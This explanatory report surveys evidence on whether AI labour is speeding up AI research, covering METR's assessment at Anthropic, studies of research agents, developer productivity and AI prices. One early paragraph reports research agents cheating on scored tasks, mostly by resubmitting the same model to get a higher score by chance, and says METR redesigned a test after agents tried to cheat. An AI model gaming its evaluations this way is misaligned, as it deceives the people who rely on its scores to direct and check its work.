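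The study also gives some support to Lambert's claim that agents repeat one another. On flattery, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95 per cent did. But the scores kept rising even though the variety of ideas did not. In one comparison, with a single run of each kind, agents closed 23 per cent of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17 per cent when they could not, so having several agents helped as long as they shared their findings.

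In the safety study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A wrong choice wasted half an hour and showed up as a low score, so the agents could make many of them. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents chose badly, but in their open-ended projects the agents could not measure how far a weak result was from a good one, and a poor choice early on could spoil the whole week.

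In a test closer to self-improvement, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated safety audit of the ten faults. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. The weaker model thus did much of a specialised job on the stronger one, but only for the faults the audit measured, and people chose both the faults and the audit.

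Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found agents breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. METR had to redesign its NanoGPT test after agents tried to cheat on early versions. The more a company relies on automatic scores to direct its research, the more it has to spend on making cheating difficult.

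### From scores to judgement

The two studies used the same model, so its general ability can't explain why it failed at one kind of research and succeeded at the other. How much this gap limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI research resembles each kind. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10 per cent of the work. If the true figure is 5 per cent and AI does all the rest, one person can direct 20 times as much work as before, but no more until the judgement used to set directions improves. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

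AI models' judgement about small research steps also seems to be getting better. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and had various models suggest a next step without seeing what came later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Because all the moments were human mistakes, this doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general, and the judge was itself an AI.

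A reliable AI reviewer could score the quality of research, and developers could use those scores to train AI systems to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of this in the AI reviews that rejected their agents' two papers. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

Even a perfect score is less useful if it takes a long time to obtain. One chip can run a 30-minute training test 336 times a week, but it can run only one test a week for a fault that takes a week to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to show up only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. They worry that safety research could therefore fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. With enough chips, more agents can run more tests in parallel, but they can't make a week-long test finish sooner.

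## What has been measured inside AI companies

Measuring how much AI labour speeds up AI research as a whole requires data on how a company's models, staff, chips and algorithms change together. Experiments on single problems cannot provide this data, and companies keep most of it secret. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

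### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

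METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch's method but adds many private tests, so Anthropic can score a model before outsiders have used it. On Epoch's index, multiplying training compute by a given factor always adds roughly the same number of points. If the AECI behaves the same way, a steady yearly gain in points means steady exponential growth. Doubling the yearly gain would then double the growth rate, turning a tenfold improvement per year into a hundredfold one.

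Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it had in the two years before. The figure depends on which models and methods go into it:

| What the estimate uses | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
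| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's account. The 95 per cent interval allows for chance variation under one method of analysis, but the result also depends on the method chosen. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR is therefore uncertain overall, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

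Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the estimate of 1.7 to Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports. The newsletter thezvi observes that the public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

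Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If Anthropic had been improving a quarter faster before October 2025 than its scores suggest, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

### Tasks that a grader can check

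The index measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

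In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between graded tasks and real work is growing. He relies mostly on other companies' data because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks had predicted. This is compatible with METR's finding, since narrow capabilities can improve twice as fast as before while broad ones improve at their old pace. But it is risky to assume, given Naam's finding, that the doubled pace extends to ordinary work.

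The index may also understate progress. METR notes that it has sometimes lagged behind the models' growing effect in the real world. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly everything in them. When a model goes from 97 to 99 per cent on an easy test, its improvement is measured only on the few questions it had still been getting wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research skills of public models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

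### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's pace of progress is now 1.9 times the old one, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 would come from AI and 0.2 from other causes. That 0.7 would be a little under two-fifths of Anthropic's present pace.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, because METR had no otherwise identical company without AI to compare with Anthropic. METR is confident about one part of that judgement, that training compute did not start to grow faster. Interviews and staff surveys also fit a doubling caused by AI. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it attributed the model's unusual jump in capability to human research.

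People can speed up AI progress by inventing new methods without any help from AI labour, and someone who saw only the models' scores might mistake this for the start of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores started higher and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

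If METR is right about training compute, the speed-up in research must be larger than the doubling suggests. Suppose a company's models used to improve each year as much as they would from a 15-fold increase in compute, through a fivefold increase in actual compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. At twice the pace, a year's improvement matches that from a 15 × 15 = 225-fold increase. If actual compute still grows fivefold, efficiency must rise 45-fold a year, about three and a half times its old growth rate. METR makes the related point that such an acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to expand remarkably fast. The calculation assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable, and it counts better data as efficiency.

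### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that its conclusions depended on this evidence. METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even METR's staff, who saw the data, disagreed about how to interpret them.

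The published report omits estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which an economist would need to work out whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. It gives the pace of improvement but not the research effort behind it, so outsiders can't calculate the return to research.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

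METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work.

In August, Anthropic publicly understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have been suspected of exaggerating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote that month. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high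 than too low, but it still thought the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

The finding about bottlenecks needs the most caution. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in its current assessment.

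A bottleneck can also be barely noticeable when AI doubles the pace of research and still prevent a much larger speed-up. If AI cannot speed up a tenth of the work in a research project, it can double the overall pace by making the rest 2.25 times as fast, only slightly more than the twofold speed-up it would need without the bottleneck. To make the whole project five times as fast, it would have to make the rest nine times as fast.

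### Code, "led" research and the research intern

AI companies publish measures of how much of their own work AI does. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. They also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024.

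People may still write as much code as before even though Claude writes 80 per cent of the total, because a fifth of eight times as much code is 1.6 times the old amount. The 80 per cent therefore does not mean that Claude replaced four-fifths of the programmers' work. If a company writes more code because code has become easier to produce, the share written by AI can approach 100 per cent without a matching fall in human effort.

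In a research note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to infer from the increase in code how much more researchers achieve. He argues that if an average line of code is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In a simple model where coding used to take up a third of a researcher's effort and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by 8 to the power ⅓, which is 2. If coding took up half of the effort, the factor is about 2.8.

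Kwa notes that other researchers at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader of the note considered the opposite case, in which a researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half her time and then took no time, she would have twice as much time for the rest and could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in lines of code therefore shows that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the extra code is of little use, but we can't tell which from the number of lines.

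A broader measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which the company put at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervise the work. In METR's interviews, however, Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. They did see "signs of life" that this could change soon.

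OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Such a system adds to the quantity of AI labour, but it could meet OpenAI's definition without making the company's research faster.

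A commenter on the Redwood Research blog calls measures of this type relatively useless because they ignore that AI changes which work a company does. If a laboratory that ran ten experiments a week adds ninety small ones that agents plan and carry out, AI "leads" 90 per cent of its experiments. But its research has become ten times as productive only if the average small experiment is as informative as the average original one.

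### Twelvefold workers in a company twice as fast

Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity in a spring 2026 survey. In October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold on average in informal polls on its messaging system. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

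METR calls the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the spring survey's question was and how long people thought about it. An average can also mislead when opinions differ widely. If nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the average is 12, more than twice what nine of the ten reported.

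Even honest and accurate answers would be higher than the company's overall speed-up, partly because people tend to think of the work that AI helps with. If a researcher does half of her work twelve times as fast and the other half at the old speed, she finishes all of it only 1.85 times as fast.

Some of the additional work is probably also worth less. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study from August 2025 in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people at length. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. An engineer who used to finish 25 tasks a week and now finishes 100 may call herself four times as productive. But if 27 of those tasks were not worth doing before, she does only 2.9 times as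 many of the kind she used to do. The other 27 have some value, though probably less than the rest.

The largest difference may come from computing power. A research team needs chips as well as people, and making its researchers twelve times as productive does not give it twelve times as many chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is one, a twelvefold uplift for every researcher multiplies total effort by 12 to the power ⅓, or about 2.3.

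That is close to METR's estimate for the company, but the agreement means little because, under the same assumptions, any personal uplift between about 2 and 27 would produce a speed-up within METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The calculation also leaves out duplicated work and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, both of which would reduce the effect on progress.

### A trial with two generations of AI

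Randomised trials could replace such guesses, but they have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers in METR's second trial were reluctant to work without AI, and that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who signed up. The data on time spent per task were also unreliable, because some participants had several agents working at once and it isn't clear how to divide an hour among tasks supervised simultaneously.

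METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

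This is better evidence than a poll, because the participants did not have to guess how they would have done with other tools. But the pilot covered a single task with a clear score, and it did not measure how much Opus 4.6 itself helps compared with working without AI. Reaching the same result in 55 per cent of the time also does not imply 1.8 times as much improvement after eight hours, because both groups may end up close together if the easy improvements run out. And since the pilot counted human time, a newer model that used far more computing power could appear more productive than it is per dollar.

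### What a doubled pace proves

Based on METR's assessment, AI labour probably now adds substantially to research at one company. It is harder to tell whether progress could keep speeding up by itself, because a single comparison between two periods does not show whether the pace is rising or falling.

Suppose that a company's score used to rise by 14 points a year, and that it rose by 27 points in the past year, about 1.9 times as much. Very different patterns can produce that gain:

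| How the pace changed | Pace at the start of the year | Pace at the end | Gain that year | Gain the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped once and stayed there | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Climbed and keeps climbing | 14 | 40 | 27 | 53 |
| Jumped, then faded to the old pace | 40 | 14 | 27 | 14 |

These patterns are hard to tell apart within the year because a company produces only a few leading models in that time and each score has some error. But METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would fit the second pattern.

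Even accelerating progress would not be self-sustaining if the acceleration depended on growing inputs from outside. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not hold compute fixed. In the earlier example, compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 45-fold. If the supply of new chips stopped, progress would at first slow from 2 times the old pace to 1.4 times, because efficiency would still be improving much faster than it used to. Efficiency growth could then speed up or slow down, depending on whether better models added to research faster than ideas got harder to find.

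The surveys allow a rough check of whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each point on Epoch's index to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. The staff estimates rose from fourfold to twelvefold in about six months, during which the score would have risen by 13 or 14 points at the pace in the table. That is only about 8 per cent per point, even before accounting for labour being just one part of research effort. The comparison assumes that the polls are accurate and that the two indexes have the same scale. The 15 per cent threshold also assumes a return to research of one, which the evidence that Anthropic withheld might contradict. Still, even the staff's very high estimates don't show that the loop is strong enough.

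Growth can also speed up without any feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of combined revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it increased. If one company earns four times as much as another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

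If a laboratory's reasoning methods improve faster than its pretraining and make up a growing part of a model's capability, the model's overall score will accelerate for a while even if both kinds of research keep a constant pace. The acceleration ends when reasoning methods account for nearly all the progress.

A direct test would hold a research group's staff and chips constant for a year or two, give it each new generation of AI, and record whether its algorithms improved faster every quarter. No company has reported such a test, and a company competing to build better models would have little reason to withhold new chips from a group. The next best evidence would be data on algorithmic efficiency and all research inputs over several years. METR saw some non-public data of this kind at Anthropic.

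### Comparing the result with forecasts

Some people who follow AI research closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These surprises are a reason to give more weight to faster scenarios, but they are weak evidence of how far the speed-up will go.

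The year before, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a larger change, a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress, and its possible effects, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Investment already had to grow at a possibly unsustainable rate to maintain the existing pace, so METR reasoned that a threefold increase might mean AI was transforming research productivity, with effects that could spread quickly to the rest of the economy.

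Anthropic's doubling is below that threshold, although the upper end of METR's interval, at 2.8, comes close. The threshold also concerned AI progress in general, so the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models is probably the better comparison. The reasoning in the pilot still applies in part. Anthropic's pace rose without faster growth in training compute, so a change in research productivity is a more likely explanation than a larger training budget.

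In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a probability of about 30 per cent that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 per cent that one would by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, not speed. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the two figures imply a chance of about 43 per cent that it happens in 2028, given that it hasn't happened earlier. OpenAI has set itself the less demanding goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

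METR's findings support such forecasts only indirectly, because AI that assists people can double a company's pace without being able to run a single project from start to finish. What AI does unaided is more relevant, and METR found early signs of unaided contributions but no major ones yet. Models are improving so quickly that two years may be enough for AI to start making major contributions. But the judgement needed to choose research directions is hard to score, and the experiments with open-ended research suggest that it may improve more slowly than the skills in the index.

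Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads gives earlier dates. Todd, quoted by thezvi, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51 per cent in February 2027 and 76 per cent in August, but if it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it passes 90 per cent in February. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being much harder than the first. Kwa used a model with only eight parameters, listed in METR's *Notes* under February 2026, to estimate that AI research would be 99 per cent automated in about 2032.

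## What AI labour has added to output in ordinary firms

Most firms that buy AI want to produce more of what they already sell. Software is the best place to check whether AI helps them do so, because developers were among the first to adopt it and their tools record every step from writing code to releasing a product. So far the gains have been large in the early steps, such as writing code, and much smaller in releasing products.

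### A company that doubled its code submissions

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

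The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12 per cent came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use.

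The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers had not inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results don't measure how much the additional code was worth.

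The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many, and the company shifted much of the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

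The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. If human review used to prevent such problems, they will later offset part of the company's gain.

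This company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so gains would probably be smaller under less favourable conditions. AI use raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Human review is also often limited in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.

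### From code to users

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

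Many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison with current non-users could be misleading. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, and tracked the difference for about 30 weeks. As a check, they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. The gains from using all three generations of AI tools shrink at every stage:

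| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, if 1 per cent more code raises the next stage's output by 0.5 per cent, unlimited code would raise that output by only 26 per cent. But they estimated the 0.25 by fitting a model to the shrinking gains and assuming that human effort at each stage stays fixed, so it isn't separate evidence that people are the bottleneck.

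The count of releases may understate the gain, because a developer who still publishes one version a month can put three times as many features into it. The estimate also covers only the small minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI. The data come from public projects, so they leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to find out whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose sharply in two marketplaces, mildly in a third and hardly at all in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

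Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional applications are poor or whether users need more time to find them. People also have limited time to use applications, so a better one may gain users mainly by taking them from others. Total downloads would then stay flat even if the software improved.

### What executives report

Few industries keep records as detailed as software's, so researchers studying the rest of the economy mostly ask managers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms. The survey reached nearly 6,000 executives, according to People Matters, a human resources news site. About 70 per cent of firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity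 over the previous three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year. Gains on particular tasks could still be large. If AI cut the cost of a twentieth of a firm's work by 28 per cent, the firm's total costs would fall by 1.4 per cent. Gains could also differ widely between firms. The average would be 1.4 per cent if one firm in ten gained 14 per cent and the others gained nothing.

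The survey measures what managers believe, and managers can't easily see a small effect. If a firm's productivity normally moves up or down by 3 per cent a year, nobody inside the firm can pick out a half-per-cent gain from AI. Managers who championed an AI project may also overstate its success. Even programmers in METR's early trial, who were judging only their own work, thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

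The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is also mostly about older technology. They revised the paper in March 2026, and coding agents had spread only since early 2025, so firms were using chatbots and autocomplete for much of the three years the survey covers. The answers are therefore weak evidence about what current agents can do for a firm.

*Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI's staff gave six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

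### What a dollar buys

AI labour can become more productive per dollar even when firms notice no change in their output. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

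Better algorithms account for an estimated factor of about 3 in the fall in price, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest. The fall was also uneven. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length. A firm that always buys the best model can therefore pay more each year even though the price of any given level of performance is falling.

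Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across the whole market instead of following the best offers. His index estimates how the posted price of a model of constant quality changed, using 21,024 prices and a capability scale based on benchmark scores. The next table converts his yearly rates into percentages:

| What the index follows | Period | Change per year | 95 per cent interval |
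|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token, constant quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | −59% to −10% |
| Price per completed task, 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |
| Price per completed task, 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |

The estimated change in the price of a completed task depends on the length of the window, the stretch of months that each calculation uses. The window's length also determines when the series can begin. The price appears to fall with long windows and to more than double each year with short ones, but neither result is distinguishable from no change. Zhu published a result for completed tasks in August and withdrew it in the November 2026 revision of the paper.

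The data on tasks are weak because the number of tokens each model needs was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume it was the same in every earlier month. If a model came to need half as many tokens for the same work, the data would not show the improvement. Zhu cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but his data cover too few of the relevant models to test it.

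Even the fall in the price per token depends on the period measured. Two months account for half of it, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. If Zhu had started one month later, the yearly fall would have been 35 per cent instead of 40. He warns that the rate applies only to the months he studied and is not a basis for forecasts.

The price a firm pays also depends on how readily it changes models. In Zhu's data, existing models became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A firm that always switches to the cheapest adequate model might see something like the fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured, while one that has built and tested a system around a single model may see almost none of it.

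AI accounts for a small part of the cost of software. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from 42 dollars per developer in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026. Some of this replaced spending on an older tool, but the AI cost per pull request still rose more than tenfold, to about 19 dollars.

Output per dollar of total cost rose. If a developer costs a hypothetical 15,000 dollars a month, the AI adds less than 6 per cent to that cost. With 1.46 times the output, the company gets about 1.4 times as many pull requests per dollar. Halving the price of AI would then reduce its total costs by less than 3 per cent, so even rapid price falls would have little effect on its results.

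### A cap or a delay

There are two common explanations for why so little of the gain in coding reaches final output. One is that slow human tasks limit output, as scarce inputs do in the growth models. The other is that firms have bought the tools but have not yet changed how they work, so the gains will come later.

The argument for a delay in AI's productivity gains relies on the history of computers. Large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions. These adjustments take years and cost money before they bring any return. A firm whose approval process was designed for ten changes a week gains little from tools that produce thirty until it redesigns the process.

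Some of this reorganisation has begun. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand the pull requests they were reviewing, and 14 per cent had agents that assigned work to other reviewing agents. Interviews suggested that developers had turned to AI for review because the number of pull requests was growing. Firms are also changing whom they employ. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that routine clerical jobs were declining while relative demand for skilled technical workers was rising.

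The strongest evidence of a delay is that developers' gains kept growing for months after they adopted AI. In a study by He and colleagues, the gain was about 50 per cent after three months and 100 per cent after nine. However, better models came out during the same months, and the study could not separate the effect of practice from that of better tools. When He and colleagues tested an invented model release date, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

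The cap explanation fits the comparison between tools somewhat better. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, so each extra per cent of commits went with about 0.31 per cent more releases. With all three generations of tools, the figure was about 0.25 per cent. We would expect this decline if each further gain in code adds less to output while human review stays the same. But the difference is small, the estimates come from different groups of developers, and 30 weeks may be too short for a team to change how it prepares a release.

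The evidence favours a cap over a delay as the explanation for the past two years. Researchers can observe work piling up in front of reviewers, whereas the gains expected after a delay are still a prediction. The delay explanation also needs a date by which those gains should appear, because otherwise disappointing results could never count against it. But the cap need not be permanent. The company whose submissions doubled raised its cap by handing review to AI, and whether that was a real gain depends on how well the code that no person reviewed holds up.

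Several kinds of data could help distinguish the two explanations. If firms need time to reorganise, teams that keep the same AI model for two years should keep improving, and their releases should catch up with their commits. If human tasks place a lasting limit on output, releases should level off within months, and new models should increase the amount of code but barely increase the number of useful products. A company could also give all its teams the same tools and let a randomly chosen half redesign their approval process. If that half did much better, it would mean that the old process had been limiting the gains from the tools.

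Such a trial would have to count failures and repairs for several years, because a team can always release more by checking less. Outside software, researchers could link records of AI use to firms' accounts and compare early adopters with similar firms that started later. Zhu recommends measuring every month how many tokens models need for the same tasks, to help track productivity per dollar.
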